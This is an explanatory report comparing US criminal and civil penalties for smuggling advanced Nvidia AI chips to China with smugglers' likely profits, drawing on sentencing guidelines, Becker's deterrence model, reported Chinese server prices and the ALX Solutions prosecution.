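# Penalties for Smuggling AI Chips to China Compared with the Profits

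## What the law can impose and how a penalty is compared with a profit

AI chip smuggling means shipping advanced processors to China without the licence that the US Commerce Department has required since October 2022 for the most capable chips. The chips are mostly Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), which AI developers install by the thousand to train and run their models. They are dual-use goods, civilian products that also have military uses. Buyers in China pay a good deal more for a smuggled machine than it costs in America. Most smuggling is done by diversion, in which someone buys the chips in the name of a permitted customer, often in a third country, and sends them on to a forbidden one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that licenses exports, investigates violations, and the Department of Justice prosecutes the criminal ones.

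Whether punishment deters chip smuggling depends on what a smuggler stands to lose, how likely the loss is and what the smuggler earns in the meantime. The main statute allows up to 20 years in prison for each violation, but prison terms are usually far shorter, and under the formula behind them the value of the chips has little effect on the sentence.

### Which exports are crimes

The licence rules identify chips by computing performance, not by name. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), which announced a Florida case, lists Nvidia's A100, H100 and H200 among the chips that needed a licence for export to China. Faster successors such as the B300 also need one. The Commerce Department can approve a sale, so the requirement is not quite a ban. The offence is shipping without approval or lying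 to get it.

Most chip smugglers face charges under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Its penalty section, the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*, covers attempts, conspiracies and false statements to the Commerce Department as well as the export itself. It also covers buying, storing, financing or forwarding goods while knowing that a violation has happened or is about to, so a warehouse owner who never signs a customs form can still break the law.

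What turns a violation into a crime is the word "willfully". Courts generally take it to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. A distributor whose clerk misreads a product code and ships a controlled server to China can owe a civil penalty. A distributor who invents a customer in Kuala Lumpur to hide a buyer in Shenzhen has committed a crime. (The invented customer is also the best evidence of wilfulness, which is why fake paperwork features so heavily in these prosecutions.)

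### The maximums

The statutory maximum for a wilful violation of ECRA is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation, and a conspiracy counts as a separate violation. Prosecutors often add two more charges. Smuggling goods out of the United States, an offence under the general criminal code, carries up to 10 years in prison, and money laundering carries up to 20. The laundering law also covers money sent into the country to promote certain crimes, which can include a wire from a Chinese buyer to an American front company.

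One defendant in the Florida case faced 18 counts. The maximum prison terms that the U.S. Department of Justice listed for them add up to 330 years, though nobody expects a sentence that long.

A $1 million fine is small compared with what a large smuggling ring can make. A separate federal rule allows a larger fine of up to twice the gross gain from the offence, unless calculating the gain would prolong sentencing too much. This is one of the few criminal penalties here that increase with the size of the scheme. A Houston company that pleaded guilty in a chip case faces this alternative fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

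In a civil case, BIS does not have to prove wilfulness, and the penalties do not include prison. ECRA sets the maximum fine at $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments had raised the fixed sum to $374,474 by 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Export Controls and Sanctions Regulatory Agencies Increase Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025). It is still $374,474 because there was no adjustment for 2026. A government shutdown had kept statisticians from publishing the October 2025 price index needed to calculate it, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026).

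The fixed sum hardly matters for AI servers, since twice the value of the transaction will nearly always be larger. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, has nevertheless called the existing maximum insufficient, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. In the same remarks, Peters described a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, as a statutory maximum. If so, the sales behind it came to about $126 million, half the settlement.

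Such penalties deter a company that has assets and a reputation to protect. BIS can also revoke that company's licences, forbid it to export, and, after a criminal conviction, deny it export privileges for up to 10 years. A shell company set up to buy one batch of servers has little money to pay a fine and no export business to lose.

### Forfeiture, and how it differs from seizure

Forfeiture is a court-ordered loss of property, in addition to any fine. A person convicted under ECRA forfeits the goods they exported or intended to export, any property used in the violation, and anything that makes up or can be traced to the gross proceeds.

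Forfeiture covers gross proceeds, so a smuggler who buys a machine for 100 and sells it for 130 can be made to forfeit the full 130, even though the profit is only 30. If the smuggler has spent or hidden the money, the procedures that ECRA borrows from drug law allow a court to take other property of equal value.

In principle, forfeiture takes more than the smuggler's profit, but the assets are hard to seize. American courts cannot reach chips running in a Chinese data centre or, in most cases, money that stayed in a Chinese account. In the Florida case, prosecutors allege that 400 A100s reached China, but the chips they named for forfeiture were 50 H200s that never left the United States.

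ECRA lets Commerce detain or seize controlled goods during an investigation, long before any conviction, but the government does not own them until there is a final forfeiture order. That order normally follows a conviction or a civil judgment against the property itself, and it gives third parties, such as an unpaid supplier, a chance to claim what is theirs. The government can also settle for less than it seized. In December 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice announced that it had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash in the Houston investigation. That figure is for property in custody, and the amount finally forfeited may be lower.

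The distinction may not matter much at first to whoever has money tied up in the goods, because servers in a government warehouse earn nothing. If the Chinese buyer paid in advance, the buyer may lose more from a seizure than the smuggler does.

### From 20 years to three or four

Judges rarely impose a sentence near the statutory maximum, which has to allow for the worst version of an offence. Terms on several counts usually run at the same time. Before choosing a sentence, a federal judge must calculate the guideline range, a range of months set out in a manual from the U.S. Sentencing Commission. The range is advisory, so the judge may go above or below it.

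The manual assigns the offence a level from 1 to 43 and places defendants in one of six categories based on their criminal record. A table converts the level and category into months in prison. Near the levels relevant here, an increase of six levels roughly doubles the prison time.

Evading export controls has its own guideline, §2M5.1 of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025). It sets the starting score, or base offence level, at 26 if the offender evaded national security controls and 14 if not. The Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), which took effect on 1 November 2026, changed neither those two levels nor the table of prison terms in months.

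At level 26, a defendant with no criminal record has a sentencing range of 63 to 78 months. A guilty plea takes off two levels for accepting responsibility, and usually a third for pleading early enough that the government doesn't have to prepare for trial. That gives level 23, or 46 to 57 months. Most first offenders whose crimes involved no violence then get two more levels off under a 2023 rule, which brings them to level 21, or 37 to 46 months. The maximum for a single count is 240 months.

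An organiser faces a longer sentence, because leading a ring of five or more people adds four levels and rules out the first-offender reduction. With a guilty plea, the score is 26 + 4 − 3 = 27, which gives a range of 70 to 87 months, still well under half the maximum.

All this assumes the higher starting level, which defendants have disputed. Yi-Chi Shih, an engineering professor in Los Angeles, had microwave chips made in the United States and exported to China. Shih argued that level 14 should apply because the controls on the chips served foreign policy. The federal appeals court for the western states disagreed in October 2024. Its opinion, in FindLaw's *United States of America v. Yi-Chi Shih*, relies on the Commerce Control List, the official catalogue of controlled goods, which gives reasons for each entry. The judges found it sufficient that national security was one of the reasons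 listed for Shih's chips, so the government did not have to show that these particular chips endangered anyone. With other adjustments, Shih's score came to 30, for a range that began at 97 months, and the sentence rose from 63 months to 85.

The reasoning helps prosecutors wherever "national security" is on the list. It leaves some room for argument where a chip's entry gives only a different reason, such as regional stability, which the catalogue treats as a separate ground. The starting level matters because a first offender who starts at level 14 and pleads guilty ends at level 10, with a range of 6 to 12 months. At that level, the manual allows probation with a period of home detention in place of prison.

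### Whether the value of the chips counts

Sentencing guideline §2M5.1 has no adjustment for price or quantity, so the offense level starts at 26 whether the case involves one server or a thousand.

For fraud, by contrast, the score rises with the loss. Under the table in force since November 2026, a loss of more than $90 million adds 24 levels, while an export scheme of the same size adds none.

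Extra charges do not make up the difference. Under the new rules for multiple counts, the judge scores each export count separately and uses the highest result, so ten otherwise similar illegal shipments score the same as one. Charging smuggling as a separate crime also does little to help the prosecution, because the smuggling statute is listed under the neighbouring guideline for arms exports, which also starts at 26 for anything beyond small quantities of guns and ammunition.

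A note in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *§2M5.1. Evasion of Export Controls* (2001) listed "the volume of commerce involved" as a factor judges could consider when choosing a sentence within the range. The 2025 manual has no such note. Judges can still consider the scale of a scheme, because federal law requires them to weigh the circumstances of the offence, and they may well go above the range for a very large one. But any such increase is discretionary, so a smuggler cannot look it up in a table beforehand.

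If someone convicted of money laundering also committed the underlying crime, the laundering guideline starts from that crime's level, which is again 26. It then adds two levels for the main laundering offence, or one for the lesser offence of spending criminal proceeds. In a U.S. Sentencing Commission example, the laundered money was an advance payment for a murder that never happened, and the score still starts from the murder plot. By the same logic, the score for laundering a chip buyer's prepayment would start from the export guideline.

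The table compares three first offenders who plead guilty. None of them led a ring.

| Step | Export count | Export and main laundering counts | Export count, no national security control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base offence level | 26 | 26 | 14 |
| Laundering | none | +2 | none |
| Guilty plea | −3 | −3 | −2 |
| First offender | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Final level | 21 | 23 | 10 |
| Guideline range in months | 37–46 | 46–57 | 6–12 |

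Professional launderers who had no part in the export are an exception. Their offense level starts at 8 and rises with the sum laundered, according to the fraud table. For $40 million it reaches 30, four levels above the starting point for the person who shipped the chips.

Fines under the guidelines are also modest. At level 21, the range is $15,000 to $150,000 for offences before November 2026 and $20,000 to $200,000 for later ones. The manual lifts that ceiling for statutes that allow very large fines, such as ECRA, so a judge can impose up to $1 million. But forfeiture and the fine of twice the gain are the only criminal financial penalties that rise with the profits of a big scheme.

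### Becker's model

To set a prison term against a profit, one needs a common unit and some way of allowing for the chance of never getting caught. The standard method comes from the economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*. Becker's proposal was to do without special theories of the criminal mind and to treat crime as a choice like any other, which a person makes when it looks better than the alternatives. In symbols, the expected value of an offence to the offender is

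EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment converted into money, and p is the probability of conviction. U (utility) is how much the offender values a given sum. The first term covers the case where the offender is convicted, and the second covers the case where they are not.

A risk-neutral offender is one who cares only about the average outcome, so that a certain $100 and a one-in-ten chance of $1,000 are worth the same. For such a person U drops out, and the formula shrinks to Y − pf. Crime pays on average as long as that is above zero. Writing G for the gain and C for the full cost of punishment, the offender is deterred when

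p × C > G

The left-hand side is the expected penalty, which is the probability of punishment multiplied by the size of the penalty. Dividing both sides by C gives the break-even rate, G ÷ C. If p applies to each shipment separately, this rate is the share of shipments that must be caught before smuggling stops being profitable on average.

For smuggled chips, G is the net profit, or what remains of the price premium (the Chinese price minus the American one) after freight, bribes, financing and middlemen's shares. It is much less than the sale price that a prosecutor puts in an indictment.

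C has to include everything the offender loses: fines, forfeited property, legal costs, and time in prison. Prison has no market price, so the usual method is to ask how much the offender would pay to avoid a month there and multiply by the number of months. The answer will be very different for a salaried engineer with a family than for someone with few other prospects, so any single figure is a guess.

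C must also include the profit itself if the offender loses it on being caught, because the formula counts G as already earned. This is easy to get wrong. Take the machine bought for 100 and sold for 130, and suppose agents seize it before the sale. The smuggler is down the 100 and has also missed the profit of 30, so C is 130. The break-even rate is 30 ÷ 130, or about 23 per cent. Now add a prison term that the smuggler would pay 200 to avoid. C becomes 330 and the rate falls to about 9 per cent. (The numbers are arbitrary. Real ones require real prices.)

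If a ring completes n shipments before anyone is arrested, its gain is n × G. The prison part of C stays roughly the same, because the guideline range is the same for one shipment as for fifty. Only forfeiture and the proportionate fine can grow with n, so deterring a large ring depends mostly on whether the government can find the money. However, a longer run of shipments probably also raises the chance of getting caught at some point, which increases deterrence.

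Not everyone is risk-neutral. Someone who dislikes risk will stay out of smuggling even when the average outcome is slightly favourable. Becker showed that for someone who likes risk, a rise in the probability of conviction deters more than an equal percentage rise in the punishment. A well-funded network that spreads its money over many consignments is probably close to risk-neutral, at least about the goods it might lose. A single buyer in Texas or Florida who signs the false forms is not, because one person can't diversify away the risk of prison.

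The formula must also be calculated separately for each person involved. For an organiser who never leaves China, p may be close to zero for prison, whatever happens to the people who packed the boxes, and C may be only the price of some lost servers and the cost of recruiting someone else.

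## What a smuggled Nvidia server sells for in China

In early December 2026, resellers in China asked about 22 million yuan (a little over $3 million) for a B300 server, which has eight Nvidia B300 chips. A year earlier, the same server cost about 4 million yuan there. The American price has risen much less, so the premium over it has grown from roughly $90,000 to around $2 million.

The premium is the starting point for estimating G, the gain in Becker's formula, but a smuggler keeps only part of it. Most of the recent figures are asking prices from people who may not have servers to sell.

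### A year of prices

Nvidia and its partners began shipping the B300 in September 2025. Late that year, a B300 server cost about 4 million yuan in China and about $500,000 in the United States, according to industry sources who spoke anonymously to Reuters in April 2026 for a report carried by The Standard in Hong Kong. By April, the sources said, the price had risen to about 7 million yuan ($1 million) in China and about $550,000 in the United States.

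In June, chip traders told the Financial Times that a server cost more than 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million (Thubron, *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*). Taiwan's TechNews summarized the same interviews on 24 June in *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026).

雷峰网's *B300半年涨三倍*, a 3 August report from the Chinese technology site Leiphone, gives spot prices (for machines supposedly in stock) of more than 12 million yuan and describes sellers changing their quotes daily instead of weekly. 财经杂志's *倒卖B300* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, reports spot quotes in Shenzhen of more than 15 million yuan in September and more than 17 million on 10 October.

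In late November, vendors in Shenzhen quoted Washington Post reporters $3 million to $3.4 million for a B300 server, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026). Around 1 December, three resellers told the South China Morning Post that the price had held at about 22 million yuan for a few weeks, according to a commentary on the newspaper's report that the website Freedom Bunker reposted. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) also gives a price of $3 million.

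| Date (2026 unless stated) | Price in China | In dollars | US price | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4m yuan | $0.59m | $0.50m | $0.09m |
| April | 7m yuan | $1.0m | $0.55m | $0.45m |
| June | over 8m yuan | $1.1m | $0.40m–$0.55m | $0.55m–$0.7m |
| Early August, spot | over 12m yuan | $1.8m | $0.55m | $1.2m |
| Early August, delivery in 8–12 weeks | 9.06m yuan | $1.35m | $0.55m | $0.8m |
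| September, spot | over 15m yuan | $2.2m | $0.55m | $1.7m |
| 8 September, contract, delivery in 4–8 weeks | 10.3m yuan | $1.5m | $0.55m | $1.0m |
| 10 October, spot | over 17m yuan | $2.5m | $0.55m | $2.0m |
| 25 November | dollar quotes | $3.0m–$3.4m | $0.50m–$0.60m | $2.4m–$2.9m |
| About 1 December | 22m yuan | $3.0m | $0.77m–$1.2m | $1.8m–$2.2m |

The dollar figures for August to October use Caijing's rate of 6.7 yuan to the dollar. At that rate, 22 million yuan is nearly $3.3 million, so the $3 million in the December reports looks rounded down.

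In early August, buyers willing to wait two or three months for delivery paid about a quarter less than the spot price, and in September they paid nearly a third less. This affects the profit estimate because only sellers with servers already in Shenzhen get the spot price. Smugglers who take orders before buying the servers get the lower price.

Premiums on earlier chips were much smaller in dollars. In June 2023, vendors in Shenzhen wanted $20,000 for a single A100, double the usual price, according to Reuters' *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips*. A trader showed the New York Times evidence of a 2024 shipment of more than 2,000 chips valued at $103 million, or about $50,000 a chip, according to The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China*. Yet in the same year, renting eight A100s cost $6 an hour in China and $10 in America,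 according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. A server with eight H200s sold for about $250,000 in the spring of 2025, only a modest premium, according to ARPU's *US Export Controls Fail to Stop Flow of Nvidia AI Chips*. That July, a machine with eight B200s, the generation before the B300, sold for 3 million to 3.5 million yuan, about 50 per cent above the American price, which left the seller a little over $100,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. The B300's premium in late 2025 was therefore ordinary for this trade, but developments since then have been unusual.

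### What the same server costs in America

Estimates of the American price run from $400,000 to $1.2 million, which is a strange spread for one product. Part of the explanation is that it isn't one product. Nvidia makes the chips, and companies such as Super Micro and Gigabyte build servers around them, with different amounts of memory, storage and networking equipment. (The Chinese contract of 8 September specified a "3T" version, which probably refers to three terabytes of memory.)

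The prices of $500,000 to $600,000 seem to be what trade buyers pay. Caijing calls its $550,000 a factory price, and The Standard attributes its similar figure to people in the industry. The range of $770,000 to $1.2 million comes from third-party listings that the South China Morning Post consulted, and it varies by maker. A public listing normally includes a reseller's margin and may include a warranty or a better-equipped machine. These differences probably explain most of the gap, though nobody has reconciled the two sets of numbers. The listings are also the most recent figures, so timing may explain part of it. Thubron's figure of $400,000 is for the DGX B300, Nvidia's own-brand version, and is hard to reconcile with the others.

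The next table shows what each price does to the premium in December.

| US price | Premium at $3.0m in China | Premium at $3.4m in China | Chinese price as a multiple, at $3.0m |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $2.50m | $2.90m | 6.0 |
| $550,000 | $2.45m | $2.85m | 5.5 |
| $600,000 | $2.40m | $2.80m | 5.0 |
| $770,000 | $2.23m | $2.63m | 3.9 |
| $1,200,000 | $1.80m | $2.20m | 2.5 |

The disagreement about American prices matters less than it first appears to. News reports usually give the Chinese price as a multiple of the American price, and that multiple falls by more than half between the top and bottom rows of the table. But a smuggler weighs the premium in dollars against a prison term, and that premium falls by less than 30 per cent.

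A smuggling ring that passes for a legitimate customer and orders dozens of machines presumably pays close to the trade price, while someone who buys one or two from a listing pays more. Smugglers may now be able to buy used servers for less. After a US rule of November 2026 restricted the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad, an unusual number of B300 systems went on resale outside China and some sellers began offering discounts, according to market notes that Freedom Bunker relays.

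### How far to trust the quotes

An asking price does not prove that a server sold for that amount. The vendors who quoted $3.4 million to the Washington Post wanted a deposit before they would show the chips, according to 世界新聞網's *中國網紅秀Nvidia禁售伺服器 喊價300萬元 比美國貴5倍*, an article in the Chinese-language World Journal, and the newspaper could not authenticate the goods. The New York Post found servers advertised for $3 million to $3.4 million on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, but could not verify the listings, and people in the trade warned that many of the sellers could be middlemen or scammers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*.

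Caijing describes how such quotes multiply. One middleman flew to Shenzhen in August, went to a hotel where he had heard an owner of B300s was staying, and found 40 or 50 people filling the lobby and the street. He asked around and learned that they were all middlemen too. After more than two hours, three of the owner's employees turned up and sat on the kerb looking at the crowd. Two months later, the man who had flown in had not closed any deals.

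With that many people passing on the same rumour, dozens of quotes can be for the same machine, so they aren't independent evidence of the price. Some sellers may have no machine at all, which would let them quote any price. Leiphone's source knew of three or four negotiations in which the seller claimed to have stock and asked for the buyer's financial documents. The source said these sellers wanted to find out what important Chinese companies were buying.

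Even honest resellers may be quoting prices for servers they can't get. A reseller in Shenzhen told the South China Morning Post that B300 servers had long been out of stock, both to buy and to rent. If so, few are actually selling at 22 million yuan.

The signed contract of 8 September is better evidence. It sets a price of 10.3 million yuan including tax, a delivery schedule and penalties for breach. It doesn't prove that the servers arrived, but it suggests that buyers were committing to pay far less than the 15 million yuan in that month's spot quotes.

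A criminal case in Taiwan offers a check on the earlier part of the series. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人*, prosecutors in Keelung allege that two businessmen resold 74 B300 servers to Chinese customers in early 2026 and gained $21,205,531 after paying for the goods, or about $287,000 a server. Most of the servers left Taiwan in January and February, when the Chinese price was probably still closer to 4 million yuan than to 7 million. At 4 million yuan and an American cost of $500,000, the premium would have been only about $90,000.

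The alleged gain is about three times what the press figures would predict. The customers may have paid nearer 5.4 million yuan, or the ring may have bought below the usual American price. If the customers paid 4 million yuan, the ring must have paid only about $300,000 a server. Either way, the case gives no reason to think that journalists were exaggerating the premium last winter, though it can't show whether they are exaggerating it now.

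Rents are a reason for some caution about the December price. In April a Chinese company could pay up to 190,000 yuan a month to rent a B300 server on a one-year contract, according to The Standard. At that rent, before electricity and other running costs, a server bought for 7 million yuan earns back its price in about three years, and one bought for 22 million in nearly ten. Rents in China have risen since April, and one reseller reported an increase of nearly 10 per cent after mid-November, but they would have had to triple to keep pace with the purchase price. In the United States, by Freedom Bunker's calculation, $3 million would rent eight B300s around the clock for about six years at late-November rates. A buyer who pays that much for a server must need it badly and have no legal way to rent one abroad. Such buyers exist, but probably not enough of them to buy thousands of machines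 at that price.

Bank loans are a poor guide to price, because the lenders may have relied on other assets or on the borrowers' credit. In November a Shanghai company pledged a rack of 72 closely related chips for a loan of 96 million yuan, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. That is 10.7 million yuan for every eight chips, and lenders usually advance less than the collateral is worth. But a second company at the same site listed a previous-generation server when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. If that server was also a 72-chip rack, its lender advanced 10 million yuan for every eight chips at a time when eight newer ones cost about 4 million.

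### From premium to net profit

No smuggler has published accounts. What can be pieced together is a list of costs, some with a figure attached.

Tax is the largest documented deduction from the sale price. Chinese law doesn't forbid buying these servers, so importers can declare them at customs and pay 13 per cent value-added tax. The 10.3 million yuan contract price includes the tax, so about 1.2 million yuan goes to the Chinese state and the seller is left with 9.1 million, or $1.36 million. If the December quotes also include tax, which is unclear, the tax on a $3 million server would be about $345,000. Buyers and sellers argue over who pays. In a Hong Kong deal for servers with chips from Nvidia's rival AMD, the seller would cover only 10 of the 13 percentage points, according to Caijing.

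Middlemen cost little by comparison. The one who waited outside the hotel had agreed to a fee of 5,000 USDT per server. USDT is a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, so the fee was about $5,000, or 0.2 per cent of the spot price in October. Owners use several layers of middlemen, partly to screen out competitors and informers and partly to distance themselves from the buyer, but even ten fees of that size would be small compared with the premium. Some intermediaries charge a percentage instead. After a bank transfer failed in the AMD deal, a mainland trading company rescued the sale by taking the buyer's yuan, paying the seller in foreign currency and handling customs and freight. It charged a commission, but Caijing's source did not disclose the rate.

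Another man in the same article brought two B300 servers from Japan, one in March and one in April. A friend had told him they were worth 60,000 or 70,000 yuan each, so he thought 10,000 yuan would be a fair cut. He later learned that the pair was worth more than 10 million yuan at Shenzhen prices. By his own account, he lost money on the job after paying for transport. People low in the chain may earn very little because they don't know what they are carrying.

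Insiders at the suppliers also profit, though the smugglers may not be the ones who pay them. In the Taiwan case, prosecutors allege that two Super Micro employees earned bonuses of about $63,000 and $84,000 on an order for 130 servers, knowing that the machines were going to China. If these were ordinary sales bonuses, as they appear to be, Super Micro paid them. One of the two had allegedly agreed to share the proceeds to keep the other quiet, according to 聯合新聞網's *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告*, an article from Taiwan's United Daily News group. The head of a dealer that advanced the purchase money expected a bonus of NT$6 million (about $190,000) from the dealer but received only about $5,000. Prosecutors also accuse that executive and two others of taking nearly NT$40 million (about $1.3 million) from the dealer by invoicing for installation work that nobody did, according to 聯合新聞網's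 *營造假機房…高階AI伺服器非法轉賣 內神通外鬼撈6億*.

Financing costs are harder to estimate because nobody has published an interest rate. A server supplier told Caijing that orders through regular distribution channels start at 128 machines, or about $70 million at $550,000 each. Buyers' deposits can cover some of that, as they did for the dealer in Taiwan. If a smuggler borrowed the full amount at a steep 2 per cent a month for three months, the interest would be $33,000 a server, which is small compared with the premium.

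Broken contracts can shift the profit from one party to another. Under the September contract, a seller who delivers late owes 5 per cent of the total, and one who resells the goods to somebody else owes 30 per cent and has to refund the buyer. The middleman from the hotel gave the example of an owner who agrees to sell a server for 7 million yuan, only for the spot price to reach 13 million by the time it arrives. The owner can sell it to a new buyer, pay the first one a penalty of 2.1 million and still make 3.9 million more than by honouring the contract. He believed that the B300s on the spot market had all got there through defaults of this kind. Buyers can also lose money to outright theft, as in a deal for memory chips in which an intermediary in Hong Kong took a payment of more than 8 million yuan and left the territory.

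Smuggled servers come without Nvidia's support, so the buyer, not the smuggler, pays for repairs. Repairers in Shenzhen were charging 10,000 to 20,000 yuan to fix a chip in July 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). The sale price already reflects any effect this has on what buyers will pay.

Neither the traders nor the prosecutors cited here give any figure for freight, bribes to officials or the fees of front companies. Freight must add some cost, since the Taiwanese servers allegedly went through Indonesia, or through Japan and Hong Kong. The bribes and fees could be almost any amount, and have probably risen with the premium.

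The cost of seized goods should not be subtracted from the profit, because it is already part of C, the cost of punishment in Becker's formula, and would be counted twice. In the Taiwan case, 56 of the 130 servers never left Taiwan. At American prices, those 56 were worth about $30 million, more than the total alleged gain on the other 74.

| Per server | Contract of 8 September | Quote of early December |
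|---|---|---|
| Price in China | $1.54m | $3.00m |
| Value-added tax | −$0.18m | −$0.35m |
| Server at the US trade price | −$0.55m | −$0.55m |
| Left for all other costs and profit | $0.81m | $2.10m |

If the costs without figures amount to between 10% and 50% of what is left, the net profit on a server is about $0.4 million to $0.7 million at the September contract price and $1 million to $1.9 million at the December quote. Those percentages are guesses, and the December range also depends on a buyer paying $3 million. At the $1.2 million American price, the December range would drop to $0.7 million to $1.3 million. These profits are for the whole chain combined, and most of the money probably goes to whoever owns the server when it reaches the buyer. An anonymous trader told the New York Post that friends in the business were making $15 million a month from B300s and other chips. At December's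 quotes, and with the American trade price as the cost, they would have to sell between 8 and 15 servers a month to make that much.

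## The Los Angeles and Tampa cases: two smaller smuggling rings

On 12 June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China, as Clough (2026) reported. The defendant probably belonged to ALX Solutions, a three-person company near Los Angeles that allegedly shipped chips worth tens of millions of dollars. In Tampa, Florida, prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 over a ring that allegedly took in $3.89 million. No plea, sentence or forfeiture order in the Tampa case was publicly known by late November 2026.

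Most of the alleged shipments date from when premiums were far smaller than they are now, so the profits were probably modest by today's standards.

### ALX Solutions

Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28 when they were arrested, ran ALX from El Monte, a suburb of Los Angeles. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* alleges that they exported controlled chips without a licence from October 2022 to July 2025. They founded the company shortly after the licence requirement began. Investigators found records of at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The supposed customers never paid ALX, but companies in Hong Kong and China did, including one that sent $1 million in January 2024.

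Agents arrested Yang on 2 August 2025, and Geng surrendered the same day. A magistrate judge released Geng on a $250,000 bond and scheduled a hearing on whether to keep Yang in custody. The complaint charged both under ECRA but did not charge the third member of the company. According to PC Gamer, Geng handled the finances and Yang was the secretary.

The announcement gives an amount for only one payment, the $1 million. Coinlive's *US Cracks Down On Illegal AI Chip Exports* reports an invoice of more than $28.4 million for a single order. An invoice doesn't prove that anyone paid, and prosecutors allege false paperwork, so this is weak evidence of how much money came in.

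ALX seems to have lost little property before the arrests. Agents searched its office and took two phones, and the announcement mentions no seized chips or cash. The agents may have stopped a December 2024 shipment, since they had learned what was really in it, but the 20 or more earlier shipments had apparently gone through.

On 16 January 2026 a Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty in Los Angeles to conspiring to export AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars", according to *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China* (Clough, 2026). The June sentence was also for conspiracy, and was announced by the same US Attorney's office that had charged Geng and Yang. The wording, place and timing all fit the ALX case, but the connection is an inference. It is even less clear which defendant pleaded guilty, because Geng and Yang are both Chinese nationals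 who lived near Los Angeles. It is also unclear whether the same person received the June sentence, or what happened to the other defendant.

### What a year and a day means

The extra day can shorten the time served. Federal prisoners who behave well can earn up to 54 days off for each year of their sentence, but only if the sentence is longer than one year. Someone sentenced to exactly 12 months serves all 365 days, while someone sentenced to a year and a day can leave after 366 − 54 = 312 days, or a little over ten months. Defence lawyers often ask for the extra day for this reason.

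Time in custody before sentencing also counts. If the defendant was Yang, and if the court had kept her in custody since her arrest, she had already spent 314 days there by 12 June. With full credit for good conduct, she would have finished her sentence at about the moment the judge imposed it. If the defendant was Geng, who was out on bond at the start of the case, most of the 312 days may still have lain ahead, with release around April 2027. (Prison programmes can earn a further reduction, though not for anyone under a final deportation order.)

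Deportation may be the heavier penalty. Immigration law makes a non-citizen deportable for violating or evading a law that prohibits exports. Geng was a lawful permanent resident and could lose the right to live in the United States. Yang had overstayed her visa, according to the Justice Department, so the government could already have tried to deport her. The same conviction would therefore be a harsher punishment for Geng than for Yang, even if their prison terms were identical.

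### Compared with the guideline range

For a first offender who pleads guilty, the guideline range is 37 to 46 months if the offense evaded national security controls. The defendant's sentence of a year and a day is about a third of the low end of that range. Even if the court had treated the defendant as a minimal participant, which takes off four more levels, the range would have been 24 to 30 months. The same Los Angeles court sentenced Yi-Chi Shih to 85 months, according to Audacy's *Hollywood Hills man sentenced to 7 years for illegal exports*.

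A judge can impose such a short sentence for several reasons. Prosecutors can ask for leniency for a defendant who helps them against others, and a member of a three-person company could have given them information about the other two. The judge can also go below the 37-to-46-month range without such a request, for instance because the defendant is young or played a small part. The choice of conspiracy charge probably made little difference, because the general conspiracy statute's five-year maximum, though well below ECRA's 20 years, is still above the top of that range.

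The range may also have been low to begin with. If the court used the lower starting level, 14, a first offender who pleaded guilty would have had a range of 6 to 12 months, and a year and a day would be one day above that range. A 12-month sentence would have been within the range and kept the defendant in prison longer.

The argument for level 14 is stronger for AI chips than it was for Shih's chips, which the Commerce Control List controlled partly for national security. When the Commerce Department added an entry for advanced AI processors in October 2022, it cited regional stability and anti-terrorism. Prosecutors can reply that the department adopted the whole rule to protect national security and said so at the time. The length of the June sentence fits either explanation. If the court did accept level 14, many other chip defendants could make the same argument, and the usual prison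 term for a first offender would be months instead of years.

### The gain for each day in custody

When prosecutors announced the arrests, they valued ALX's chips in the "tens of millions" of dollars, which means at least $20 million, but they gave no figure for its profit. Premiums in those years ranged from very little on some chips to about 100 per cent on the A100 in mid-2023, and part of that went to other people in the chain. The table gives a rough estimate, assuming that ALX kept 5, 10 or 20 per cent of its sales as net profit, that three people shared it equally, and that one of them spent 312 days in custody.

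| Net profit as a share of sales | Gain per day in custody, $20m of sales | Gain per day in custody, $50m of sales |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,100 | $2,700 |
| 10% | $2,100 | $5,300 |
| 20% | $4,300 | $10,700 |

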